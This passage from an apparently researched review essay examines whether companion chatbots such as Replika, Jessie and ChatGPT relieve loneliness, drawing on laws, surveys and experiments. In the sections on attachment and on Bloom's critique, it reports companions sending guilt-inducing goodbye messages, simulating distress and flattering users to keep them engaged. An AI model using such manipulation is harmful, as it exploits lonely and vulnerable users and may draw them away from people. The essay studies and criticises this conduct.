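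California moved in the same direction in September 2026 with a law on chatbots and minors that imposes time limits and requires safety plans. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies like OpenAI could face legal liability under it. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. The Senate committee's analysis cites his parents' claim that he had been using ChatGPT as a substitute for human company.

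### Four chatbots under six definitions

Applying the definitions to particular chatbots shows how much they differ. Consider four:

- **Replika**, set up as a friend, which remembers the user and sends messages first.
- **A detective on Character.AI**, whom a user has written and who talks about nothing but his cases.
- **ChatGPT** with its memory switched on.
- **A bank's service bot** that runs on a language model and remembers customers' earlier enquiries.

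The legal entries in the table are readings of the texts, not court rulings.

| Definition | Replika | Detective | ChatGPT with memory | Bank's bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only if the user sets it up as one | No |
| Hwang and colleagues | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| New York's 2025 law | Yes | Only if he asks about the user's feelings | Probably not | No |
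| California's SB 243 | Yes | Probably | Probably | No, if people use it only for customer service |
| New York's 2026 bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exempt if it can't discuss anything else |

Everyone agrees that Replika is a companion, and almost everyone agrees that a bank's chatbot is not. A detective character on Character.AI is harder to classify because the platform hosts a huge variety of characters, some of them more like interactive fiction than friends. Under New York's 2025 law, a detective character that never asks how the user is feeling wouldn't count as a companion, unless a court treated the whole platform as one system.

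The definitions differ most over ChatGPT. New York's exclusion depends on what the company "primarily" designs and markets the system for, and OpenAI can point to years of advertising about work and study. California's depends on whether people use the bot "only" for such purposes. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet and then mentions a divorce is no longer using it only for work. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads California's law to mean that, outside the listed exemptions, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether it is a companion. The technology site Built In also reads the law as covering general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT when people can use them for more personal conversations.

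Even a bank's bot can be hard to classify. Suppose a widow uses it to close her late husband's account and tells it how quiet the house has become. A bot that runs on a language model may well reply with sympathy, and if it has a memory it may ask next month how she is getting on, even though nobody at the bank intended a relationship. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* makes a similar point about the Oregon and Washington laws, which leave it unclear whether service bots that retain information and personalise their replies are companions. New York's 2026 bill would exempt the bank's bot only if it couldn't respond to the remark about the house at all.

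A purpose-based definition lets loneliness researchers tell in advance which apps to study. But it rules out the possibility that people find company in an assistant, so it is a poor starting point for finding out how many do.

### What heavy users do with each

Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Participants ranked sixteen possible roles for the chatbot, and the researchers scored the ranks from 16 (most important) to 1 (least important). The table gives the average scores for some of the roles.

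| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Tool | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

The top roles almost exactly match the marketing, which supports the product view. Replika users also reported much more love for their chatbot (an average rating of 6.6, against 2.4) and were more willing to trust it with personal admissions. But they ranked Replika equally highly as an assistant and as a partner, and both groups put "advisor" near the top. The overlap on advice is unsurprising, since advice is one of the main things people want from friends and a large part of an assistant's job.

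Rankings show only the order of the roles, so a score of 7.2 for "friend" could come from people who see ChatGPT as a bit of a friend or from people who had to rank the word somewhere. The researchers' interviews with 15 users of each chatbot are more informative. Fourteen of the Replika users mainly wanted company, and thirteen of the ChatGPT users mainly wanted a tool. But about half the Replika users also used it for practical tasks, such as writing help or language practice, and about a third of the ChatGPT users had come to use theirs as a confidant or counsellor, including a 23-year-old who felt isolated after moving to a new city. Others refused to use ChatGPT this way, some because they feared becoming dependent on it.

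As one might expect, Replika's users scored higher on loneliness, but only by 0.3 standard deviations, a small difference. It lost statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made, while a slightly larger gap in depression remained significant. That isn't good evidence that the two groups are equally lonely, because a study with about 100 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 or more and could easily miss a real gap of 0.3.

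The two chatbots probably also overlap less for ordinary users than they did in this sample. The researchers recruited partly through online groups for fans of each chatbot, and people who spend over three hours a week with ChatGPT have had more chances than most to confide in it.

### How many people use assistants for company

The contrast is much larger in app reviews. De Freitas and colleagues trained a language model to detect mentions of loneliness in reviews of chatbot apps, and found them in 19.5% of Replika's reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. However, reviewers tend to write about what they got an app for. A student who uses ChatGPT for essays every day and for comfort once a month will probably write about its help with essays.

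The percentages also don't account for the difference in size between the apps. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, while Replika had 2.5 million active users. If reviewers were typical users, which they surely aren't, there would be 400,000 lonely ChatGPT users (0.4% of 100 million) and about 490,000 lonely Replika users (19.5% of 2.5 million). So the two apps could have had similar numbers of lonely users, even though the percentages make ChatGPT look like only a tool. ChatGPT has also grown a great deal since.

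Surveys that ask people directly find many more. Before starting a trial of relationship-seeking AI, Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Young people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to have done so. The researchers also report that 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used AI designed for companionship. These are presumably shares of the 33%, since only a third of the sample had used AI for company. If so, about 22% of British adults had used a general assistant for company or support, and fewer than 2% had used a dedicated companion.

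This is the best evidence for the use view, though the question was broad enough that someone who once asked ChatGPT how to cheer up after a bad day could truthfully say yes. The 8% who use chatbots this way weekly are a better guide to how many people have something like a relationship with one, and that share is still several times the share who had used a dedicated app.

Researchers at OpenAI, working with outside economists, found that about 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT were about relationships and personal reflection. This figure counts messages, while the British survey counted people, so many people could use an assistant for company even if nearly all messages to it are about other things. Suppose 100 adults each send ChatGPT 1,000 messages a year. Then 1.9% of the total is 1,900 messages. If 22 of the adults wrote all of them, each sent about 86 a year, or more than one a week.

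Some published claims put this kind of use much higher. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review* that called therapy and companionship the top use of generative AI, and the California committee quotes researchers who found sexual role-play to be the second most popular use in a million ChatGPT logs. These claims and OpenAI's low figure can't all be true of the same users. OpenAI has a commercial reason to play down these uses, but it can sample from all of the app's traffic, so its figure is probably more accurate for ChatGPT as a whole.

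### A month with a plain chatbot

Surveys can show that people turn to assistants for company, but not whether they become attached to them. To test this, Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI about their companions, then invited some of them to talk once a week to "Study Bot", a text-only chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had no name, face or character of its own. After each session, participants rated Study Bot on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companions, including how human it seemed and how attached to it they felt. Of the 110 people who completed the first session, 84 completed the fourth.

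In the first week, participants rated Study Bot much like their own companions on many measures, apparently because they carried their habits over to it. In the second week, its ratings fell well below those for their own companions, but the gap narrowed from the third week. By the fourth, the average difference in attachment was about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Participants still felt that their relationship with Study Bot was clearly less intense, and saw it as less able to have feelings. The researchers project that most of the gaps would close after two to four more sessions, but this is an extrapolation beyond the four weeks they observed.

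The paper concludes that even general-purpose chatbots can evoke experiences like those people have with their own companions, but its evidence supports a narrower claim. The instructions for Study Bot began "You are an AI companion" and told it to listen when users shared their stories, and from the second session it had access to earlier chats. By any definition based on purpose, it was a companion with a plain interface. The participants already used companions, so the results may not hold for anyone else. The 26 who left may have liked it least, which would make the later ratings look better. Even so, the study shows that people can get quite attached to a companion without an avatar, a name or an invented life story.

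The researchers also analyzed users' perceptions of their own companions together, and only "agency", the apparent ability to think, plan, remember and communicate, was consistently linked to the sense of a relationship. How human the chatbot seemed added little once they accounted for agency. This is a correlation from a survey, so attachment may also lead people to credit a chatbot with more agency. But if agency does matter most, companies that make their assistants more capable will also make them better companions, whether or not they intend to.

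### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5. According to Manoli and colleagues, so many users complained that the company temporarily restored GPT-4o and began making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier".

OpenAI had seen signs of attachment a year earlier. Its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, which the California committee quotes, describes testers who seemed to be forming connections with the model. One message read, "This is our last day together." The report warned that people might form social relationships with the AI and need less human interaction, which could help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships.

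The episode fits poorly with a definition based purely on purpose, because OpenAI had never sold GPT-4o as a friend. It also complicates the idea that a companion's character comes from the software around the model. After the switch, users still had ChatGPT and could have given it the same instructions, but a different model wrote the replies. Some people had grown used to the old model's manner, and a prompt apparently couldn't fully bring it back.

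The complaints can't show how many people had lost a confidant and how many missed a familiar writing aid. OpenAI's promise of a warmer GPT-5 suggests the company thought tone was a large part of the problem. People who build their own companions on such models run the same risk, because even if they keep the persona and memories in their own files, the company that runs the model decides how long it stays available.

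## Four views on companion chatbots as an answer to loneliness

The people who complained when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o plainly valued it, but that does not show it was good for them. Companies that sell companions, and some psychologists, think that companions relieve loneliness. Many critics consider them a poor substitute for people, and some researchers think that the same chatbot can help one user and harm another. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, an essay for *The New Yorker*, Bloom (2025) argues that users would lose something even if a companion cured their loneliness, because loneliness pushes people to repair their relationships.

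The camps overlap. Bloom, a psychologist, makes one of the best arguments against companion chatbots, but he also makes some of the best for them and co-wrote a paper called "In Praise of Empathic A.I."

### The case that companions relieve loneliness

Suppose Sam wants to go over a bad job interview at two in the morning. Sam's sister Ana is asleep, and by the weekend she may be tired of hearing about the presentation. Jessie, a companion chatbot, replies within seconds and answers the tenth retelling as kindly as the first. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, also uses the example of a 2 a.m. text and describes what the researcher Desmond Ong and his colleagues call the "AI advantage".

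Critics accept that companion chatbots have some benefits. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, find that companions lack a good deal, but they note that a chatbot has no job, doesn't sleep and can't get bored. The user also has no favour to return, whereas help from a friend can create a sense of obligation. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, accuse the industry of exploiting loneliness, but they acknowledge research suggesting that companions offer cheap emotional support, and they report that users praise them for not judging. This probably matters most to people who are ashamed of being lonely.

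Bloom also observes that rich people can pay for company, but there isn't enough money or staff to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener every day. Pets help some people, but not everyone can look after one.

De Freitas and colleagues think conversations with companion chatbots help people by making them feel heard, and a long-standing theory of intimacy explains how that could work with a machine. As Smith and colleagues describe it, closeness starts when one person reveals something personal and another responds. If the response makes the speaker feel understood, validated and cared for, the speaker feels closer to whoever gave it. This depends on the speaker's perception, so if Jessie's question about the presentation makes Sam feel understood, Sam should feel closer to Jessie, whether or not Jessie cares.

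De Freitas came to this view partly by trying a chatbot himself. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he heard the claims of Replika's investors in 2022 while working on a business-school case study. He then wrote instructions for a friendly chatbot, talked to it for fifteen minutes a day and found that it made him feel better. He now argues that although people have traditionally met their need to belong through other people, companions can provide some of the same benefits. He and his colleagues limit their claim to "momentary" loneliness, which they say companions reduce at least over a day and a week.

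Companies promise more than that. Replika's website describes its chatbot as "Always here to listen and talk. Always on your side." Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that most people want more social connection and that chatbots could help.

One objection is that the comfort rests on a fiction. In *A fake friend* (2025), Tan, a law professor in Singapore, describes a companion called Danielle. For the relationship to be enriching, Tan writes, "I had to believe she was human. I couldn't." But many users don't seem to need that belief. Smith and colleagues describe "dual consciousness", in which a person knows that the chatbot can't care and feels the connection anyway. One example is the woman who programmed her companion's wake-up and was still moved when it looked up her old dream school.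 Smith and colleagues also cite a theory that people react to a chatbot automatically, as if to a person, and only then remind themselves that it is a machine. Lonely people may be less likely to remind themselves.

The cognitive scientist Molly Crockett, whom Bloom quotes, raises a different objection. She says studies that find chatbots more empathic than doctors are "rigged against us humans" because they ask people to behave like bots and perform transactional tasks. In her view, people with a frightening diagnosis want care from people who are part of their lives, not a chatbot's advice. Bloom thinks she is right, but that this is little use to someone who has no such people, for whom the fair comparison is between a chatbot and nobody. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger doesn't think chatbots can replace relationships, but she made much the same point to *Fortune*, saying "it's not nothing".

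Bloom applies the same test to harm. In *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (Nautilus, 2025), he compares companions to self-driving cars, which will kill some people but may kill fewer than human drivers do. Some people become depressed or delusional after talking to a chatbot, and Bloom asks whether this happens more often than it does after talking to a therapist, a mother or a best friend.

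If these arguments are right, a chat with a companion should relieve loneliness more than other ways of passing the time, and perhaps as much as a chat with a stranger. Chatbots that make users feel more heard should help more, and lonely people should gain most because they have the most loneliness to relieve. It is less clear that the benefit should build up over months, since each chat could bring relief without making the user less lonely the next week. Companions could be worth having even if the relief were only temporary, but they would not do much for chronic loneliness.

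### The case that companions are a poor substitute

Routledge (2026), writing in *Fortune*, argues that people's deepest social need is "mattering to the people who matter to us", not support on demand. Sam can't matter to Jessie in this sense. If Sam never opens the app again, nobody will wonder why, though the app may send an automatic message asking. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley, whom Osmonbekov interviewed, thinks that a conversation with a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by someone. On this view, a lonely person can really feel heard by a chatbot, but that is only part of what they are missing.

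Smith and colleagues, who study relationships at the University of California, Los Angeles, make the intuition more precise. They use a definition of a close relationship as one in which the partners' influence on each other is strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting, and check whether a user and a chatbot meet it.

Companion chatbots pass the frequency test most easily. Users can talk to them many times a day, sometimes for hours, although some apps reserve longer or more complex conversations for subscribers. The result for diversity is mixed. Replika's users talk to it about science, sex, current events and their mental health, but they only talk, while friends and families also eat together, do chores and bring up children.

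In one survey of 92 users, the average relationship with a companion had lasted about six months, and some last for years. But time matters in a friendship because each meeting builds on the ones before, and Replika users complained of repeatedly having to teach their companions the same basic facts, including the user's name. This objection is quickly becoming outdated. Smith and colleagues expected memory to improve, and some newer companions already keep records of the relationship and use them in later messages.

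Companion chatbots fall furthest short on strength of influence, because it runs almost entirely one way. Users report that their companions have changed their moods and habits, but users can change only what the chatbot says, which is little compared with how people shape each other. Smith and colleagues argue that the user loses by this, since making sacrifices for a partner can bring pleasure and improve the relationship. If Sam drives Ana to the airport at five in the morning, they may both feel closer, but Jessie never needs a lift. Better technology may well fix a companion's memory, and robots may one day give it a body, but it is harder to see how an engineer would give it needs that a user could really meet.

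Smith and colleagues also ask whether companions can perform the three functions they attribute to close relationships: creating a sense of connection, providing support and helping people grow.

Companion chatbots can create a sense of connection, for the reasons that De Freitas and colleagues give, but they can't choose their users. Part of the pleasure of making a friend is that they could have preferred someone else's company but didn't, whereas a companion shows interest in anyone who downloads it. Smith and colleagues think this may explain why people in one experiment liked human partners more than Replika, although Replika's messages were more positive.

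Companions support people well when words are enough. Readers in one study rated a language model's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, and people who shared good news with a chatbot felt about as connected as those who told a person. Companions can offer little support beyond words. Smith and colleagues add that users lose something by having nobody to support in return, because helping others benefits the helper and may lengthen life.

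The last function, growth, rests on a theory that people form relationships partly to expand themselves. They pick up a friend's interests and feel safe enough to try out new sides of their own character. A chatbot that never judges is a good place to explore a sexual identity or practise a language. But many companions adapt to the user's manner and opinions, so the user mostly gets their own views and manner back, and the novelty wears off. In one study, new Replika users talked to it for an average of 20 minutes on the first day and about 10 minutes a day from the third day onwards.

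Critics also claim that companions crowd out friends. If they didn't, a companion might still be worth having alongside friends, as a book or a dog is. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Yutong Zhang, who studied users of Character.AI, calling AI companionship a "social snack". By this comparison, a companion eases loneliness without providing what friends do, and people who use one heavily tend to neglect their friends. Zhang's colleague Dora Zhao adds that companies design companions to promote engagement, which makes it harder to limit their use.

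Chatbots can displace friends by taking up time or by meeting a need that friends would otherwise meet. Sam can't spend the same evening with both Jessie and Ana, but even ten minutes with Jessie may remove Sam's reason for ringing Ana. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, suggest that people may socialise less if chatbots give them the benefits of a relationship without the effort of keeping one up. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes a similar trade-off, though the evidence there comes from students reading about imagined scenarios. If need matters more than time, even light users could drift away from their friends, and a study that only counted hours would not show why.

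The remaining argument is that many users have nobody. This is a strong argument for people who are in that position, but they are probably a minority, since most lonely people in the British study that Bennett describes had no obvious lack of contact. For that majority, the alternatives to a companion chatbot include talking to a sister or a colleague, as well as being alone. Those conversations might not help, though, since some people are lonely precisely because nobody around them understands them.

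People who hold this view expect the relief from companion chatbots to fade within weeks and heavy users to see less of other people. They also expect an ordinary acquaintance to help a lonely person more over time than a very attentive chatbot, because acquaintances have needs and friends of their own.

### Why people bond with a chatbot and look after it

People grieve for companions, which seems odd if companions offer so little. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) explains this grief with attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe the bond between infants and their caregivers. According to the theory, an innate system makes people seek out someone reliable when they are under stress. Once attached, they try to stay close to that person, suffer when the person is gone, turn to them for comfort (a "safe haven") and draw from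 them the confidence to go out and deal with the world (a "secure base").

De Freitas finds all four signs in users of companions. Some keep the app open while they work. Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology he and his colleagues asked about, and only losing a pet ranked higher. His loneliness experiments suggest that companions comfort people. He admits that the evidence for a secure base is the thinnest. It includes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university.

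That gap matters for loneliness because someone can stay close to a companion, miss it and take comfort in it while seeing less and less of everyone else. Only a secure base implies that an evening with Jessie makes it easier for Sam to apply for another job or go to a party.

De Freitas also claims that companions are "hyper attachment" objects, meaning that they provoke attachment with unusual force. He compares them with possessions, celebrities, pets and people on seven features:

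- whether they respond to the individual;
- whether they seem to empathise;
- whether they are always available;
- whether they seem to have an inner life;
- whether they affirm the individual's feelings;
- whether they refrain from judging;
- whether they make the individual want to look after them.

Only companion chatbots have all seven features. Pets don't seem to understand or affirm people's feelings, while people are often busy and sometimes judgmental. The comparison explains the appeal of companion chatbots well, but it is less convincing as a ranking because it includes only features that they have. If De Freitas had added touch, practical help and having freely chosen the other person, the chatbots would no longer rank first.

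The most original part of his paper is about the care that users give. He argues that, alongside the attachment system, people have a caregiving system, which responds when someone else seems distressed or vulnerable. Many companions express needs and worries, and De Freitas cites an audit of five companion platforms that found emotional manipulation on all of them when users said goodbye. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" He calls leaving a "double whammy" because the user gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need them.

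De Freitas's account changes the argument about mutuality. Smith and colleagues worry that users miss the chance to look after someone, but on this account many users feel they already do, and their care goes to a program that can't benefit from it. That would be a third way for companions to displace people, since a user who worries about Jessie may worry less about Ana. De Freitas thinks the risk is greatest for adolescents and for older people who have lost relatives or pets. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) makes related suggestions and singles out traits including high attachment anxiety in the chatbot, a tendency to make users protective, and the lack of any natural end to the relationship.

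De Freitas makes two predictions to test his account. If researchers strengthen users' attachment, for example by having the chatbot disclose more about itself, guilt-inducing goodbyes should keep people in the conversation more effectively. Users who feel responsible for their companion should also lose more human contact than others, even after researchers control for how much comfort they seek from it. The paper reports no new data and tests neither prediction. He thinks attachment can do people good and doesn't want to prevent it. He would keep the constant availability and sympathetic replies but remove the simulated distress.

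### The case that it depends on the user

Smith and colleagues call for research into who benefits from companions, who suffers and in what circumstances, without concluding that companions are bad for people. They expect people who use a chatbot to practise social skills or get quick advice to do better than people who use it to avoid company.

Three researchers in Singapore, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, develop this idea into a fuller theory in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026). SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes the paper as a framework that organises existing studies, not a new experiment. Zhang Qiyang says that whether companions are beneficial or harmful is "the wrong question", and that researchers should ask who benefits, who bears the risks and why.

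Their answer is that companions help people who already have close relationships more than people who don't. People with strong families and friendships use a companion as a supplement. They might use it to rehearse a difficult conversation, or to calm down until a friend is free. People who are isolated, or who can't get mental health care, are more likely to use it in place of human contact. They then get less practice with people and their social skills decline, which the researchers call "social deskilling". Presumably this makes friends harder to find and the companion harder to give up. Sam, who has Ana, would probably be fine, but a widower whose children live abroad might not be.

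The researchers borrow a model from safety science, in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. For example, a user with few friends might rely on an app designed to hold their attention, in a country that regulates it like any other consumer app. The researchers consider regulation the most pressing gap and recommend limits on manipulative features, mandatory procedures for users in crisis and more support for real-world connection.

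In 2002 the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues found that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little. SmarterArticles points out that a lonely person in a 1990s chat room was at least talking to other people, so the divide could be sharper with companion chatbots.

Business incentives may widen it further. In an opinion piece, *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, Uğuz (2026) argues that isolated, grieving and very young people are more likely to form intense attachments, which makes them ideal users for a product that relies on engagement. If so, companies have a reason to attract the people their chatbots help least.

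The view that the effect depends on the user can fit almost any result unless its defenders say in advance who will gain. Zhang Qiyang and her colleagues do, but the opposite prediction is just as easy to defend. Isolated people may gain the most, because people with full social lives have little loneliness to relieve. A doctor who believed this might recommend a companion chatbot to an isolated widower, while one who accepted Zhang's theory would suggest a lunch club instead.

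Much of the existing evidence comes from surveys, so it can't settle this. Stanford HAI researchers found that heavy users with small social networks had lower well-being, but people who are already unhappy and have few friends may be more likely to turn to chatbots.

### The case that loneliness has a use

Bloom worries about what happens if companions succeed, whereas the other critics expect them to fail. He draws on the late neuroscientist John Cacioppo, who described loneliness as a biological signal like hunger, thirst or pain. For most of human history, people who lost touch with others risked dying and leaving no descendants. Loneliness made isolation hard to bear, which helped keep people together.

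Loneliness works by prompting people to act. A lonely person may text a friend, turn up for brunch or open a dating app. They may also ask themselves what they are doing to drive people away, and try harder to control their temper or take an interest in others. Bloom gives the example of a woman named Creasy, who described feeling lonely after returning from Europe. If her friends don't share her passion for Italian futurism, he suggests, her loneliness gives her a reason to explain it better or stop going on about it.

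A companion chatbot could remove the pain of loneliness without reducing the isolation. Bloom compares this to how phones relieve boredom, which also prompts people to look for something better to do. He writes that curing boredom with word games is "a bit like sating hunger with M&M's".

Bloom also fears that companions will give users false feedback. Powerful people are often surrounded by flatterers, and the flattery rarely makes them better people. A teenager whose companion is always fascinated by his monologues may never learn to notice when a listener is bored, and an adult whose digital friend never pushes back may forget how to apologise. In Nautilus, Bloom says that people need friction from others who disagree with them and have things of their own to say.

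Critics who compare companion chatbots to a snack expect the loneliness to return. Bloom fears that it won't, and that people will settle into a life with few friends because it no longer hurts. On his view, better companions are more dangerous.

For some people, however, the pain serves no purpose. Bloom himself says that loneliness in some elderly or cognitively impaired people is a signal they can't act on, and that comforting them is humane. His example is an 80-year-old with dementia whose family never visits. A chatbot would talk to this person for hours, however often they repeated themselves. Doctors likewise give painkillers to patients with incurable conditions, even though pain can be a useful warning.

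The exception may be wider than Bloom suggests. Perlman and Peplau report that chronically lonely people are more inclined to blame something they can't change. For them, the pain doesn't suggest anything to do. Loneliness probably works best as a signal when it is recent and has an obvious remedy, as it does for a student who has just left home. Bloom's argument is therefore strongest for the young, whom he worries about most, and weakest for the chronically lonely, whom companions would most need to help.

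He doesn't think disaster is inevitable. People still meet for drinks despite TikTok and Candy Crush, and users can ask a chatbot for less flattery and more disagreement. But if he is right, some users will become less lonely and also make less effort with other people. A student who is content with a companion chatbot and has stopped going to parties counts as a success on the UCLA loneliness scale, so researchers would also have to ask about users' social lives.

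### Four questions of fact

Data can't settle all of this disagreement. Bloom thinks dealing with a real person has a value of its own, and Tan objects to building a relationship on an illusion even if it brings relief. But much of the disagreement depends on four questions that researchers can investigate.

**Does the relief last?** Few people dispute that a chat can cheer up a lonely person for an evening. If the benefit lasted for months, companions would begin to resemble the better human programmes, and the comparison with snacks would fail. Bloom's worry would become more pressing, since it applies only to companions that work.

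Loneliness scores alone can't show whether companion chatbots reduce human contact, because people can feel less lonely while seeing fewer friends. If contact does fall, the remedy depends on whether chatbots take up time, reduce the need for company, or draw care that would otherwise go to people. A limit on daily use would do more about the first cause than the other two. Ordinary AI assistants may also reduce human contact. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely and saw more people, although most had used the assistants mainly for productivity.

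**Does companion design matter?** If chatbots help by making people feel heard, a caring persona should relieve loneliness more than a plain assistant does. If the persona mostly deepens attachment, it may keep people talking without making them less lonely. If it makes little difference either way, the definitions that separate Replika from ChatGPT will matter more in law than for relieving loneliness.

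**Who gains?** An average effect can hide differences between groups. Suppose a trial gives companion chatbots to 100 people with plenty of friends and 100 with almost none. If loneliness falls by 0.3 standard deviations in one group and rises by 0.3 in the other, the average effect is zero, whichever group benefits.

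## Does the relief last?

Researchers have run experiments lasting from fifteen minutes to five months to test whether chatbots reduce loneliness and whether the effect lasts. People usually report feeling less lonely right after a chat, but weeks later, chatbot users have usually scored no better on a standard loneliness scale than people who did something else. The main exception is a five-month study of Replika.

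### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

In April 2023 De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people online and assigned each to one fifteen-minute activity. Some talked to the companion chatbot Jessie, some talked to Jessie after being told it was a person, and some talked to another participant. Others watched YouTube or did nothing. Before and after, they rated how lonely they felt at that moment by scoring three statements from the UCLA loneliness scale, such as "I feel left out", on 100-point scales.

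| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Jessie, believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Jessie's effect was a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small, and about the same as the effect of talking to a person.

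The table covers only 227 people. The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 participants for failing a comprehension question, then removed people who hadn't followed instructions and the 63% of the deceived group who had guessed that they were talking to a chatbot. About three-quarters of those who failed had missed one confusing question, about whether the survey had asked them to predict their feelings or report them. The results held when the researchers put these people back in, so losing half the sample is less worrying than it would normally be.

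The claim that Jessie did as well as a person needs more caution, because with about fifty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The human partner was also another paid stranger, with fifteen minutes to talk and no prospect of talking again, so the comparison leaves out much of what people get from one another. Jessie's lead over YouTube was modest too, at less than 4 points out of 100.

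In their 2026 version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, De Freitas and colleagues add a check on two rival explanations and conclude that neither distraction nor disclosing something personal accounts for the benefit by itself. De Freitas also reports that a companion relieved loneliness more than writing in a journal did.

Asking people how lonely they are before a chat could affect their answers afterwards, by making them think about loneliness and about what the researchers hope to find. In another experiment, with 713 people, the team therefore asked only once, after the chat. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among people who had talked to Jessie and 36.9 among those who had used a bot that handled only grammar, unit conversion and arithmetic, a gap of 0.4 standard deviations. Irritation with the limited bot probably doesn't explain the gap, because a week earlier the same bot had left people's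 loneliness almost unchanged.

### Jessie every day for a week

In a seven-day experiment in April 2024, the researchers asked 406 people to talk for fifteen minutes a day to a version of Jessie that had a memory, and to rate their loneliness before and after each chat. Another 420 people only rated their loneliness, once a day. The main results come from those who completed all seven days, 314 in the Jessie group and 362 in the control group.

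| When people answered | Average over the week (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Jessie group, just before a chat | 36.6 |
| Jessie group, just after a chat | 30.7 |
| Control group, once a day | about 36 |

The control group's average is an estimate from the paper's statistical model, about 5 points above the ratings people gave after a chat.

People felt less lonely at the end of a chat than at the start, with loneliness scores falling from 36.6 to 30.7. The drop was largest on the first day and then held steady, so the benefit didn't wear off within the week. But any pleasant break might produce a similar drop, and so might wanting to give the researchers the answer they hoped for. A separate group of 246 people, who only imagined talking to Jessie, predicted a drop of 4.4 points, about three-quarters of the real one.

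People who had just talked to Jessie rated their loneliness 5 points lower than similar people in a control group who hadn't. Comparing Jessie users' ratings at the start and end of the week would overstate its effect, because both groups became less lonely. The control group only answered questions, yet its ratings fell by about 1.4 points a day, or 8.5 points from the first day to the last. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. People may also give milder answers when they see the same questions every day.

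Neither figure shows whether the benefit lasts until the next day. The ratings before each chat are more useful for that, because the previous chat was a day earlier. If its benefit had lasted, the Jessie group would have started each session less lonely than the control group. On average they started at 36.6, against about 36 for the control group. The Jessie average includes the first day, before anyone had met Jessie, and the control figure is approximate, so these figures don't rule out a small lasting benefit. But the relief from each chat seems to have gone by the next day.

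The 2024 working paper says that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", but the journal version claims only "momentary" reductions.

Dropout could make the benefit look larger than it is, since 23% of the Jessie group left early, compared with 14% of the control group. Each daily session took the Jessie group about 20 minutes and the control group less than two. If the 92 people who left the Jessie group would have had no benefit, the gap of about 5 points would shrink to about 4 across the whole group (5 × 314 ÷ 406). The researchers reran the analysis with the dropouts included and got similar results, so dropout probably isn't a serious problem.

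### Three weeks of Replika

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested a commercial companion over a longer period. They randomly assigned 183 online volunteers from the United States and elsewhere to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants completed the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. They earned $110 plus bonuses for regular use, and sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. The 155 people who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week.

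Loneliness never differed significantly between the Replika and word-game groups, but that doesn't prove that Replika had no effect. Comparing two groups of about 78 people reliably detects only differences of around 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is close to the best that human programmes achieve. The trial could easily have missed a benefit of 0.25 standard deviations.

For security reasons, the researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying. This was sensible, but people usually become close by disclosing personal things, so the instruction may have weakened the process that is supposed to help.

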